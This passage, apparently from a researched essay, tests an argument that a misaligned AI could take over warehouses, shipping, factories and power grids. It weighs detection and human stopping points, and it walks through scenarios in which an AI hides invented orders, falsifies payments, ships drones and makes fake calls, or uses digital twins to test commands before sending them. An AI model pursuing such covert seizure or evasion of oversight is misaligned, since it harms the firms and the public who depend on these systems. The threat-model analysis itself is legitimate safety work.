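Workers are therefore part of what lets software operate the warehouse. The software can't pick up most items with a robot, but it can direct a worker to pick up almost any item by shining a light on its compartment, as long as people keep coming to work.

### How often the records are right

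All of this depends on the database matching the shelves, and in shops it often doesn't. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops belonging to one retailer and found 65 percent of them inaccurate, meaning that the recorded quantity did not match the quantity in the shop (Chicago Booth). Only 2.7 percent of the variation in accuracy was between shops, compared with 26.4 percent between product categories, so a few badly run shops were not to blame. The problem has lasted, and Glock (2025) puts the share of products affected at 50 to 70 percent.

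These figures don't apply directly to Kent. Shoppers pick things up and leave them on the wrong shelf, which was also a problem for Amazon's cashierless shops, but they can't enter a fenced robot area. Warehouses make errors too, though. Supply Chain Management Review reports that at one large electronics retailer, 25 percent of a new shop's stock records were wrong before it opened, probably because of errors at the distribution centre.

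The Tauber Institute project at Amazon found that picking and stowing accounted for 47 percent of inventory defects across the company's North American warehouses. The students identified seven warning signs in data on how people were working, and arranged for workers to get feedback almost immediately. In a pilot for picking, defects fell by 68 percent at Kent and by 30 percent across the network. The project shows that the system records the workers as well as the goods, though these figures don't give the error rate itself.

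Even a low error rate matters to a plan that relies on many records. Suppose each of 100 records has a 0.99 probability of being right, and that errors are independent. The probability that all of them are right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A plan that needed every record to be right, and never checked any, would fail nearly two times out of three.

A real warehouse does better because people and machines keep checking. Every scan compares a record with an actual object, so an error can be caught before the next step. If a picker finds a compartment empty, software can request a copy from another location. If these checks caught and fixed nine out of ten errors in time, each step would go right with probability 0.999, and all 100 would with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.90. Errors also cluster in certain kinds of product, as DeHoratius and Raman found, so a given batch of 100 is more likely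 to contain no errors than this simple calculation suggests.

People still have to check that the stock record is accurate. Amazon has had separate teams for this, and they spent 60 percent of their hours counting stock, according to the Tauber Institute's *Amazon North America Customer Fulfillment ICQA Elimination* (2021). The paper describes a plan to have pickers and stowers count stock during their normal work and eventually abolish the separate teams. The institute's students estimated that this would save Amazon over $1 billion in three years. An AI that took over the building and lost the workers would start with an accurate record, but the record would become less accurate with every dropped or misplaced item. Machines might do some of the checking, since the stowing robots already photograph each compartment to judge how much room is left.

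### The October 2025 outage

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, disrupted dozens of major online services, including the chat app Signal and the game Fortnite. Chan (2025), in *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, reports that AWS began to recover after about three hours.

The AWS outage also affected Amazon's own operations. AfroTech, citing CNBC, reports that warehouse and delivery workers couldn't get into internal tools, including an app that lets them draw part of their pay early. The website that outside sellers use to manage their business with Amazon also went offline. Built In's *AWS Went Down — and Took the Internet With It* adds that workers on Reddit reported several internal systems down. These accounts show that at least some of the tools people use in the warehouses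 depend on computers elsewhere. Reddit posts can't establish how many warehouses stopped, or for how long, and the pay app does not control the movement of shelves.

Amazon could therefore disrupt a warehouse remotely if an AI took control of it. Shutting down the whole cloud would do a lot of damage elsewhere, since banks and government services also went down in October, but Amazon could presumably cut off only that warehouse's access. People on site could also stop the robots or stop working. These options only help if someone realises that something is wrong.

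### Could an AI use a warehouse unnoticed?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejected the AI takeover story in an article for the newsletter Understanding AI. One reader replied in the comments that automated systems already have a lot of power in the physical world. The reader argued that a rogue AI that infected an Amazon warehouse could send any product anywhere, and that the workers would be "none the wiser" because they only take items off shelves and pack them as the machine directs. The AI could then make fake phone calls to persuade gullible recipients to unpack, assemble and release swarms of toy robots or drones under its control.

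Warehouse workers do many jobs, such as checking goods for damage and clearing the robots' floor, but none of these involves asking who ordered an item. A picker sees a light on the compartment to pick from. If software invented a few hundred orders a day at a site that handles a million items, the people in the building would have little reason to notice. Stock counts would not reveal the invented orders either, because the software could truthfully record the items as shipped.

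The discrepancy would show up in the accounts, because some of the stock belongs to outside sellers, who expect Amazon to pay them when it sells. The AI would have to falsify payments as well, or hope that the company wrote the losses off as ordinary theft. Someone in an accounts department might therefore notice the discrepancy even if the pickers did not.

The AI could get drones without infecting the warehouse. Anyone with a payment card can make a robot fetch a pod by placing an order, so an AI with some money, however obtained, could order the same drones through the website and attract less attention. Controlling the software would also let it take goods without paying and withhold them from other people. Withholding goods on any significant scale would cause complaints within days.

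The reader had also suggested that an AI could cause traffic jams. Lee called the reader's examples good and interesting, but he had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to an AI taking over the world. He acknowledged that he might not be thinking hard enough. The reader answered that it depended on what "taking over" meant, since an AI could get its way by making it harder for certain people to vote or get to meetings. Lee replied that this was a very different claim from human extinction. The reader thought it would be bad enough if an AI pushed people closer to nuclear war as a side effect.

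The workers might not notice, as the reader said, but Lee was right that this doesn't help an AI much. Once the parcels leave the warehouse, the plan depends on a lot of people believing a phone call. Elsewhere in the comments, Lee argued that an AI trying to build a serious army would need permits, factories and skilled workers, and that someone would notice and stop it. A warehouse full of consumer goods would supply few of those things.

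The warehouse also depends on other people to restock it. At a million items a day, the 18 million units that Kent held in 2016 would last 18 days without deliveries.

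## Shipping containers, barcodes and trade documents

A warehouse receives goods from thousands of companies, most of which keep records on their own systems. Software can follow a product from one company to the next only if both label it the same way. Shared labels therefore matter to premise 3 of the inheritance argument, that someone other than the builder can use what firms build.

### The box and its number

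The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the dimensions of shipping containers and the shape of the steel fittings at their corners, so a crane in Rotterdam can lift a container packed in Vietnam. Dockers once loaded sacks, barrels and crates by hand and had to know which they could safely stack on top of others. Now whoever packs the container needs that knowledge, while the port needs a crane that can grip the container's four corners.

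Owners also paint an ISO number on every container, such as CSQU 305438 3. The first three letters identify the owner, and the U marks the box as a freight container. Six digits of serial number follow, and the last digit is a check on the rest. To calculate it, software gives each letter a fixed value (C is 13, S is 30, Q is 28 and U is 32), multiplies the ten characters by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and adds the results:

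13×1 + 30×2 + 28×4 + 32×8 + 3×16 + 0×32 + 5×64 + 4×128 + 3×256 + 8×512 = 6,185

Dividing 6,185 by 11 leaves a remainder of 3, which matches the last digit. If a clerk typed 305439 by mistake, the remainder would be 9 and the software would reject the number.

The check digit makes the number reliable, but the number identifies only the box. The shipper packs and seals the container and declares its contents, and the carrier usually accepts the declaration without checking it. Carriers often write "said to contain" before the cargo description to avoid vouching for it. Since July 2016, an international safety rule has required shippers to supply a verified weight before a ship can load a container. This catches some false declarations, but it would miss fireworks declared as toys of the same weight.

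An AI that could read every carrier's records would know where most containers were but would know much less about what was in them. It could also exploit this gap, as smugglers do, by sending goods under a false description.

### Barcodes and product passports

Most of the products inside a shipping container carry barcodes that follow the standards of GS1, the organisation behind the numbering system for retail goods. EAN Finder's *GS1 Sunrise 2027* (2026) explains that the striped barcode holds only a product number, so every identical tube of toothpaste has the same one. Two-dimensional barcodes, mainly QR codes, can add a batch number, an expiry date, a serial number for the individual item and a web link. According to GS1 (2026), the industry aims for every shop checkout to be able to read them by the end of 2027. Striped barcodes will not disappear then, and GS1 UK expects both types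 to be in use for a period.

A serial number would let software tell one tube of toothpaste from another, but only if the manufacturer prints it and somebody scans it. A barcode has no transmitter, so the record of a tube usually ends at the checkout.

The European Union is adding more data by law. Its digital product passport is an electronic record of key information about a product. For batteries, the European Commission makes the company that puts the finished battery on the market responsible for creating and maintaining the passport. The Commission opened a central registry on 20 July 2026, according to EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026). A month later, companies did not yet have to register passports, according to Ibec's *Digital Product Passport Launched* (2026). Passports become mandatory for some types of battery on 18 February 2027.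 GS1's *European Commission Launches the Digital Product Passport Registry* lists other product groups the registry will support, including clothing, steel, tyres, furniture and toys.

The battery data may not be ready by February. In a Commission survey of 91 industry participants, most of them large companies, only 15 percent felt very confident that their supply chains would have the data by then, according to CDX's *EU Commission Holds Second Industry Webinar on Battery Digital Product Passport* (2026).

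CMS's *Key development in the EU Digital Product Passport* explains that the product data stay decentralised and companies register the identifiers, so even a complete set of passports would not be a central database of Europe's goods. An AI might use a passport to learn what a battery contains, but it would need other records to learn which warehouse had one. The information also comes from the seller, as it does in a container's declaration. Premise 2 needs a small amendment here, because the law requires firms to produce this data whether or not it is profitable.

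### Ownership on a sheet of paper

The largest gap in the digital record of trade is the bill of lading, a document that a carrier issues when it takes charge of goods. According to Guy's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust*, the bill serves as a receipt for the goods, evidence of the contract to carry them, and a document of title, which gives its lawful holder the right to the cargo.

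As a document of title, a bill of lading helps strangers trade. An exporter in Brazil doesn't want to give up a load of wood pulp before the buyer in China pays, and the buyer doesn't want to pay for pulp that may not be on the ship. The exporter can send the bill through a bank, which releases it when the buyer pays. The carrier then hands over the pulp to whoever presents the bill. While the ship is at sea, the buyer can sell the cargo by passing on the bill, or a lender can hold it as security.

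This works because a sheet of paper can only be in one place. An exporter who could email the same file to two buyers could sell the same pulp twice. The law was also an obstacle to replacing paper, because it treats whoever possesses the bill as possessing the goods, and English law did not recognise possession of an electronic document.

Paper is slow, however. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia gives the example of a shipment from Australia to China that waits for weeks while the bill passes through banks in London and Singapore. Carriers sometimes release cargo without the bill if someone signs a letter of indemnity, promising to cover any loss, so the paper is not an absolute barrier. But the carrier has to trust whoever signs the letter.

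Software companies began offering electronic bills of lading in the late 1990s. Their platforms recorded who controlled each bill, and users signed a contract to treat that record as binding. The contract bound only those who signed, so the exporter, the carrier, the buyer and any banks all had to join the same platform. More than a dozen platforms now compete for users.

Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 gave an electronic trade document the same legal effect as a paper one if it is on a reliable system. The system must distinguish the document from any copies, prevent more than one person from controlling it at a time, and end the previous holder's control when the document is transferred. The Act matters well beyond Britain because many shipping contracts use English law. Few other countries have such laws, though, and in June 2026 a UN treaty to allow fully digital cargo documents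 was still waiting for ratification, according to Gonçalves (2026), in *ICC launches tracker to map digital cargo document treaty progress*.

That month, five platforms adopted a shared framework that lets bills pass between them. A common registry records which platform controls each bill, so that nobody can duplicate it or borrow against it twice. Guy is general counsel of the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), the carriers' group that developed the framework, and he considers the legal and technical foundations complete.

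Carriers already have much of the information on a bill of lading in their computers, so an AI with access could read it even if the bill was on paper. A paper bill mainly limits the AI's ability to act on it. An AI with a trading company's login could transfer an electronic bill, and the right to the cargo with it, without anyone handing over a document. The carrier would still have to release the goods, and a court could reverse the transfer.

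Guy argues that a PDF is little better than paper, because other systems can't use what is in it. This is less true now that AI models can read a scanned page and extract the figures.

### How much is still on paper

Carriers issue around 45 million bills of lading a year, and only 1.2 percent were electronic in 2021, according to gCaptain. In 2023 the chief executives of the Digital Container Shipping Association's member carriers promised to issue half of their bills electronically within five years and all of them by 2030 (DCSA, *100% eBL by 2030*). The electronic share was nearly 5 percent in the first half of 2024 (Global Trade Review, *eBL adoption doubles to 5% but barriers to digitisation remain, DCSA finds*). By November 2025 it was 12.8 percent, according to *Unlocking Digital Trade* (2025), a presentation from FIT Alliance, a coalition of trade bodies.

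The presentation describes this as on track for 100 percent. The share will reach 100 percent in 2029 if it keeps doubling about every 14 months, but it will still be below 40 percent at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by about five percentage points a year. The last companies usually take the longest to change, so the carriers will probably miss their target even if the next few years go well.

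Less trade depends on a paper bill than these figures suggest. Guy cites a McKinsey estimate that paper bills accompanied roughly 40 percent of containerised trade transactions in 2022. Companies that trust each other, such as two branches of the same firm, often use a sea waybill instead. A sea waybill does not carry ownership, and nobody has to present it to collect the goods.

HKUST's *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption* (2026) uses a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of the firms that knew a great deal about electronic bills still used only paper, compared with 33 percent of those that knew something about them, so ignorance does not explain why so much paper remains. A company may have to use paper if its bank or a foreign customs office insists on it. In the same survey, nearly half of companies used electronic bills, but only a fifth of banks supported them, according to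 Global Trade Review's *Half of firms eBL-ready but bank adoption lags, survey finds*. Banks had earlier helped set up their own digital trade platforms, but most of these have closed, and Global Trade Review's *Digital trade finance* (2026) finds that many banks are now waiting to see what others do.

The savings can also be small. *UK government weighs approach to trade digitalisation after major research project* (Basquill, 2026) describes a British exporter of healthcare training technology that cut its paper trade documents by 90 percent and halved the administrative time per shipment, but its overall costs fell by only 2 percent. The same government research found that small firms were comfortable emailing PDF invoices but rarely used electronic bills of lading.

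Many companies use both paper and digital documents. In Germany, three quarters of logistics firms use digital freight notes, but only 7 percent use only digital ones, according to Bitkom's *Digitale Frachtbriefe* (2026). Running two systems is wasteful, but it lets companies fall back on paper if the digital system fails.

### Automated ports

Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 container terminals with some automation, or 9 percent of about 850 main terminals worldwide. They tend to be large and occupy 14.7 percent of the total terminal area. Fifty of them automate only the lifting and stacking of containers in the yard. The others also automate the vehicles that carry containers across the terminal, and some have automated or remotely controlled cranes for unloading ships.

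The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* (2021) counted 53 partly automated terminals, about 4 percent of the world's total, according to Hansa (2021). The number of automated terminals has since risen by 43 percent. Their share has not really more than doubled, because the 2021 figure of 4 percent implies a total of about 1,300 terminals. The two counts also use different definitions: the 2021 report found no fully automated terminals, while in the later count a terminal can be "completely automated" even if a person operates the ship cranes from an office.

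The evidence that automation makes ports more productive is mixed. Hansa summed up the 2021 report's answer as "it all depends". Freight News describes what appears to be the same study. In that study, remotely operated ship cranes had mixed results, and the effect on costs depended heavily on local wages and on how many workers the machines replaced. A port with low wages has little reason to automate, so premise 2 will hold only in some places.

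Ports are also slow to share data. Only 5 percent have fully implemented digital systems, according to a Kalé Logistics study in ITLN's *Only 5% of ports have fully implemented digital systems* (2026), which cites customs barriers, fragmented data sharing and a shortage of digital skills as causes. Kalé sells software that connects the companies and agencies using a port, so it benefits if people think ports need more of it.

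### Maersk without its computers

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of Denmark's Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company. The US Central Intelligence Agency later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. The attack affected loading and unloading systems at 76 of Maersk's ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Ships could still sail, but terminals no longer had the files that listed what was on board.

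Maersk's staff went back to working by hand, taking bookings over WhatsApp and personal email, keeping lists in spreadsheets and taping paper documents to containers. According to SecurityWeek, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that a ship arrived at a port every 15 minutes and that staff processed 80 percent of the normal volume manually. The figure is round, and Snabe was not a neutral judge of his employees' work, but Maersk clearly kept a lot of cargo moving.

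Snabe said Maersk went ten days without IT, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. In that time, he said, the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which would normally take six months. Deloitte, which helped with the work, puts the full rebuild at five weeks in *Delivering sustainable transformation*. Snabe may have counted only the days until the main systems were running again. He estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million, or about 1 percent of Maersk's revenue that year.

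The staff had several advantages that workers in an Amazon warehouse would not have. A dockworker can read the number on a container without a computer, and containers stay put until someone moves them. Almost all the bills of lading were on paper, so most of the proof of who owned the cargo presumably survived. Many employees also still knew how to arrange a shipment by phone.

Staff still had some of their data, though, and their phones worked, as did the computers of their customers, their banks and most rival carriers. Ten days of extraordinary effort at one company suggest that in 2017 people could have disconnected a hostile AI from one large carrier with bearable losses, but they are not good evidence that people could run world trade for a year without computers. Disconnecting a carrier will cause greater losses if ownership records move onto electronic platforms and fewer employees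 remember how to work by hand.

The NotPetya attack on Maersk also shows how easily a hostile program can disrupt many ports at once. But disrupting ports takes far less knowledge than running them, and the attack did not make the attackers any more able to deliver a container.

### The dockworkers' contract

Until 30 September 2030, the *Master Contract* limits how far shipping companies can automate on the US East and Gulf coasts. It is an agreement between the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents employers, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days, then suspended the strike after the two sides agreed on pay. They did not reach an agreement on automation until January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

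The contract prohibits fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, defining "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also prohibits remotely operated cranes for unloading ships. Employers can install new remotely operated cranes in the yard, but a union member must control how each one moves cargo to and from ships and trucks. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator per crane.

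The limits on office work are stricter. Employers may not use automation, AI or quantum computing for clerical work. If a trucking company books an appointment, a union clerk has to check the details and enter them in the terminal's software. When the truck arrives, a clerk must look at it in real time, not on a recording, and confirm that it matches the appointment.

These rules leave the terminal's data as complete as before, but put a person at the point where much of it enters the system, which would make it hard for an AI to fake a truck's arrival. A false appointment might still get through if its details looked ordinary, since the gate clerk checks the truck against the appointment without opening the container.

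The contract also gives a few clerks read-only access to records of who has viewed or changed information in the software. The union wants this access so it can catch employers who give its members' work to someone else, but the same records might also expose an intruder. A terminal that uses technology in breach of the rules must pay $10,000 a day. If it refuses to acknowledge the breach, the dockworkers can refuse to work.

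An employer has to notify the union before buying most other new technology. The two sides then have 120 days to negotiate locally. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The union can therefore delay a new system for seven months or more, but can't always block it.

MIRI expects firms that keep people in charge to lose out to firms that don't. On these coasts, employers have less to fear from local competitors because the same contract binds them all. Fortune reports that port operators complain of falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, but a ship with cargo for New York can't unload it in Singapore. Their nearer competitors are on the US West Coast, where Los Angeles and Long Beach already have automated terminals. According to S&P Global (2023), the ILA's president showed members a video claiming that automation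 there had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs.

The dockworkers were protecting their jobs, not guarding against a misaligned AI, but they kept the power to stop the ports by refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to take away this kind of power. The union has already renewed the ban on full automation once, and it will have to negotiate again before the current contract expires in 2030.

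## Digital twins of factories

Manufacturers call a detailed software copy of a factory a digital twin, though they also use the term for software that does much less. A carmaker that wants to build a new model on an existing assembly line needs a far more detailed record than the number that identifies a shipping container, including the gap between each pillar and the passing car. The line may also have changed since anyone last measured it, whereas a container changes little during a voyage.

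### Models, shadows and twins

*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorts research papers by which way data flow between an object and its software copy. In a digital model, nothing flows automatically, so somebody has to update the copy by hand. A digital shadow receives data from the object automatically but can't affect it. In a digital twin, data also flow back automatically, so a change to the copy changes the object. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the first two with a car, whose design file is a model and whose dashboard display of speed and mileage is a shadow. An app that shows the cabin temperature and lets the driver change it is closer to a twin.

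A shadow can therefore make a factory readable to an AI, but only a twin in this strict sense lets the AI operate it. Kritzinger and Karner found few papers about full twins and more about models and shadows. Six years later, *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024) noted that people often present a shadow as a twin. Research papers are an imperfect guide to what factories have installed, but companies selling the software have even more reason than researchers to call a shadow a twin.

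Some definitions also let a person carry the data back to the physical system. According to *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a twin's output can return as control, corrections or recommendations. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a study for several US government agencies, likewise counts feedback that passes through a human. On these definitions, a factory can have a digital twin that only produces advice for a manager. An intruder who took control of such a twin could mislead the manager but couldn't move a machine.

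### BMW's virtual factory

BMW has described its factory models in press releases and a technical paper. The company began scanning its vehicle and engine plants in 2020, using portable laser scanners and drones. By March 2023 it had scanned more than seven million square metres indoors and 15 million outdoors, according to Hatzel's *BMW Group at NVIDIA GTC*. About 15,000 employees were already using the scans in a web browser to look around plants and take measurements, according to Friedrich's *All BMW Group vehicle plants to be digitalised using 3D laser scanning*. BMW now combines the scans with data on buildings, equipment, logistics and vehicles, and with simulations of manual work. In 2025 this "Virtual Factory" covered more than 30 production sites, according to Schmerbeck's *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*.

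Turning a scan into a usable model takes several steps, which *From a Point Cloud to a Simulation Model* (Petschnigg, Spitzner and colleagues, 2021) tested on 13 workstations of a car assembly line. Three of the paper's four authors worked in BMW's factory planning department. At each workstation, the team set up a laser scanner in four positions while the line stood still and took about 500 photographs. Software merged the results into a cloud of over a billion points in space. About 40 percent of the points were noise, mostly from motion blur and shiny paint, and the team removed the last of it by hand.

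A neural network then labelled every remaining point as "clutter" or as part of a car, a hanger, the floor, the ceiling or one of four other kinds of object. Another algorithm grouped the points into individual cars and hangers. Finally, software matched each one to a design file and placed the design at the same position in a video-game engine.

On two workstations that the team had kept out of training, the network labelled between 94 and 95 percent of points correctly. It could also flag its own doubtful labels. Each weight in this type of network has a range of likely values instead of a single one, so the team could run it repeatedly with different values and average the results. They measured its uncertainty about a point as

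U = −Σ p log p,

where p is the average probability that the network gave to one class of object, and the sum covers all nine classes. U is zero if the network is certain of one class, and highest if it considers all nine equally likely.

Dropping about 7 percent of the points, the most uncertain ones, raised accuracy to about 97 percent. A stricter threshold dropped 11 percent, including nearly all the walls and columns, because signs, bins and fire extinguishers had hidden so much of them from the scanner. A planner may therefore have to choose between a more accurate record and a more complete one. Using every point, the software placed the cars and hangers within 25 millimetres of their true positions in each direction. After the milder threshold was applied, one hanger was about 70 millimetres out in two directions, possibly because the dropped points included features the software needed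 to place it.

Planners use the Virtual Factory mainly to check whether a new car will fit through the production line. Staff used to guide a real car body along the line, often over several weekends, and in the paint shop they sometimes had to empty and clean the dip tanks. BMW says the simulated check takes three days instead of almost four weeks, and it projects that the Virtual Factory will cut planning costs by up to 30 percent.

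The planners also compare layouts for robots and logistics. BMW's announcements describe people making these decisions, and none describes the software sending a command to a running line. People also have to scan the plant and rebuild it in software, so on the strict definition the Virtual Factory is closer to a model than to a twin. In 2023 Hatzel still listed part numbers for production materials and the ability to locate a fault within seconds as future additions.

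By 2025 BMW was also adding AI agents to the software. A misaligned agent there could study dozens of factories with the company's permission. It would have the access that premise 4 of the inheritance argument requires, but that access would be read-only.

### Why a model drifts from its plant

A digital twin is easiest to match to a factory when the factory is new. BMW planned its plant in Debrecen, Hungary, entirely in software, and claims that this let it install the production lines exactly as in the digital twin, according to Yahoo Finance's *BMW Hungarian plant readied for series production of the BMW iX3* (2025). After that, any unrecorded repair makes the twin less accurate.

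Older plants start with worse records. Petschnigg and colleagues write that many have only two-dimensional drawings, which don't show every later renovation. A layout can be up to date in one part of the building and obsolete in another. The building may also lack the cabling and outlets that newer digital equipment needs.

New scans correct some of this. The BMW planners aimed to scan a plant once a year, at a cost of about €855,000 in a worked example with hypothetical plant sizes. On that schedule, the model would be six months old on average. They also considered mounting scanners on forklifts, which would detect changes sooner but also pick up every place where a forklift had parked. In 2022, BMW was developing scanning robots so that updates would need no extra staff.

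Even frequent scans can't detect wear inside a machine. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) points out that laser scanning captures only surfaces, so a new gearbox and a nearly worn-out one can look the same. Sensors help. The Japanese robot maker FANUC, for example, monitors its machine tools for changes in accuracy. But a sensor can reveal only the kinds of fault it measures.

Workers' adjustments are harder to record. Suppose an operator has learned to tighten a clamp a little more for steel from a particular supplier. If the clamp has no sensor, the adjustment will not be in the scan or any live feed, and the operator may never have mentioned it.

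Planners also leave some things out on purpose. Petschnigg and colleagues omitted clutter from the finished simulation because it didn't matter for planning, much as the Prussian foresters' tables omitted undergrowth. The National Academies endorse this kind of choice, recommending that a twin be detailed enough for its purpose. This is sensible for the owner, but an AI with a different purpose, such as running the line without its staff, might need a toolbox that the planners had counted as clutter.

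The National Academies' study treats drift as a research problem. A twin needs continual checking because the physical object, the data and the decisions the twin supports all change, and standard methods for validating simulations don't cover this well. The study found that people had paid little attention to maintaining twins after building them. It also found that the difficulty of joining twins of separate components limits how fast anyone can build a twin of a complex system, which is a serious problem for a whole factory. Many of the people the committee heard from thought the publicity about digital twins went beyond the evidence.

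Some of the work since then has been on basic concepts. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that classifying twins by data flow leaves out what they consist of. *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model* (September 2026) still compares definitions based on data flow with others based on structure. This disagreement need not prevent practical progress, but it makes it hard to count the factories whose twins can send commands.

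### What passes between firms

A factory's owner rarely makes all the machines in it, so a full twin needs data from other companies. Data from different programs can also be hard to combine. At Debrecen, BMW's planners used separate programs from several suppliers for buildings, layouts, logistics and vehicles. BMW says that NVIDIA's Omniverse, the platform behind the Virtual Factory, lets planners and suppliers share their data without compatibility problems.

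Engineers have also developed common standards. Petschnigg and colleagues recorded the positions of cars and hangers in Automation Markup Language, an open format for exchanging factory data. The Asset Administration Shell is a standard way of describing a machine so that other companies' software can read the description. ISO 23247 is a framework for digital twins in manufacturing, and *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024) notes that it covers personnel, materials, processes and documents as well as equipment.

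Standards are little help if the data is disorganised. *Digital Twin in Industries* (2024) finds that small and medium-sized firms often struggle with a mixture of databases and inadequate systems for processing them. The National Academies add that organisations still lack widely adopted standards for producing data. AI models are good at converting data between formats, so this obstacle will probably shrink.

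Secrecy is likely to last longer. BMW can send a supplier only a section of a scan. The supplier may not want to reveal how its machine works, and the National Academies list data ownership and intellectual property among the problems to solve in sharing data. The owner of a factory is therefore likely to have the fullest copy of it, but even the owner may have only the outer shape of some machines.

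### Lights-out factories

A "lights-out" or "dark" factory runs with so few people that it could, in principle, operate in the dark. One example is the Chang'an car factory in Chongqing, which opened in 2024. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the factory has more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles, assembles a car every 60 seconds, and can "theoretically" run without human labour.

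Such a factory may still employ hundreds of people, as the phone maker Xiaomi's factory in Beijing does. In 2024 New Atlas quoted Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, as saying that all the factory's "key processes" were automated. *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, a February 2026 report by Schmidt, puts automation at 81 percent. Both claims can be true, because Xiaomi decides which processes count as key and the 81 percent may cover others too.

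Schmidt describes a production line with 220 employees. People clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians step in when the factory's software sounds an alarm. VnExpress' *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* reports that workers also move assembled phones to the packaging equipment and load components into the machines that fill circuit boards. The line makes 600 phones an hour, while a conventional one makes 300 with about 450 employees, so output per employee is roughly four times as high. These figures appear to come from Xiaomi, which invited Schmidt and did not allow photographs.

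FANUC, which sells robots and uses them to build more robots, gives a similar picture of its Japanese plants in *Introduction of Factories*. Its machining shops can run for long hours without people, including nights and weekends, because a robot can load one blank after another into a stationary machine. Assembling heavy parts involves more awkward movements, and workers and robots still do it side by side.

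Some plants have moved the remaining staff out of the building. Wu and Hong (2026) visited an ore-processing plant belonging to the steelmaker Ansteel for *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Two large mills grind ore while robots inspect the equipment and clean up, and staff run the entire process from a control centre two kilometres away. At a machine-tool factory in Shenyang, Wu and Hong found almost nobody at ten in the evening. Driverless carts brought metal parts to more than ten large machines, and robot arms clamped the parts in place. A manager said productivity had risen by 50 percent. Previously, one person could look after at most two machines and had to load and unload them by hand.

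Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). They installed more than 600,000 that year, but the total grew by only about 400,000, which implies around 200,000 were taken out of use. An AI that inherited the world's robots would therefore have to keep replacing them. China has about two million robots, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which has the second most, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

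The IFR counts reprogrammable manipulators with at least three axes of movement, which in most factories means an arm that stays in one place. Reprogramming can give the arm a new task within its reach, but it can't change the gripper or bring the arm different parts.

### What an outsider could run

Suppose an AI copied BMW's Virtual Factory and had no other access to the company. It would know the size and position of most large fixed objects at dozens of sites, and the movements planners expected workers to make. It could work out whether a different car would fit down the line, or which part of the building would be the worst place for a fire. But it would not know which machine had been malfunctioning that week, and it couldn't start a conveyor, because the copy isn't connected to one.

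A live shadow would be more useful. Xiaomi's software shows output, yield and signs of developing faults, so an outsider reading it could tell that a machine was about to fail, but would still need a technician to repair it. With a strict twin, or a hacked control system, the outsider could also send commands and run the automated steps until materials ran out or something jammed.

Ansteel's plant is the best case for the inheritance argument here. Its staff already control the whole process remotely, so anyone who took over their system could presumably send the same commands. Grinding ore is also much simpler than making phones, which takes more than 200 steps at Xiaomi. But the steel balls and linings inside a grinding mill wear away, and somebody has to replace them. Whoever took over might need little more than a password to run the plant for a day, but they would need a maintenance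 crew and suppliers willing to deliver to keep it running for a year.

A digital twin and a control system are more dangerous together, because an intruder could test a command on the twin before sending it to the machine. The National Academies (2023) warned that tightly integrating a twin with its physical counterpart can increase the security risks to that counterpart, and that protecting them will take more cybersecurity than before.

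People on site can usually stop a machine by hand or cut its power. But in a machining shop that runs unattended all weekend, an intruder who took control of the machines might keep it until Monday morning, unless someone watching remotely noticed sooner. Until then, the machines could cut only the metal already in the building, with the tools already fitted.

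## Power grids, their blind spots and their remote switches

An intruder in an unattended machining shop would run out of metal by Monday, but the machines would stop immediately if the electricity failed. Warehouses and ports also depend on the grid, as do the computers that an AI runs on. An AI that wanted to keep what it had seized would need a working grid. Running the grid takes constant adjustment, because supply has to match demand every second.

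### What a control room can see and do

In Spain a single company, Red Eléctrica, operates the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power across the country. Distribution companies take power from these lines and deliver it to homes and businesses. Sensors in substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage, measure voltages and power flows and detect which switches are open. A control system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects the readings every few seconds. It also sends commands to the substations, so an operator can open a switch hundreds of kilometres away.

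Sensors make errors, and some places have none. Software called a state estimator deals with both problems by using the laws of physics. Suppose sensors report that 100 megawatts (MW) enter a junction and that 58 MW and 38 MW leave it along two lines. Power can't disappear at a junction, so at least one reading is wrong. The software looks for the values that obey the physics and fit the readings best, by minimising

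J = Σ (z − h)² / σ²,

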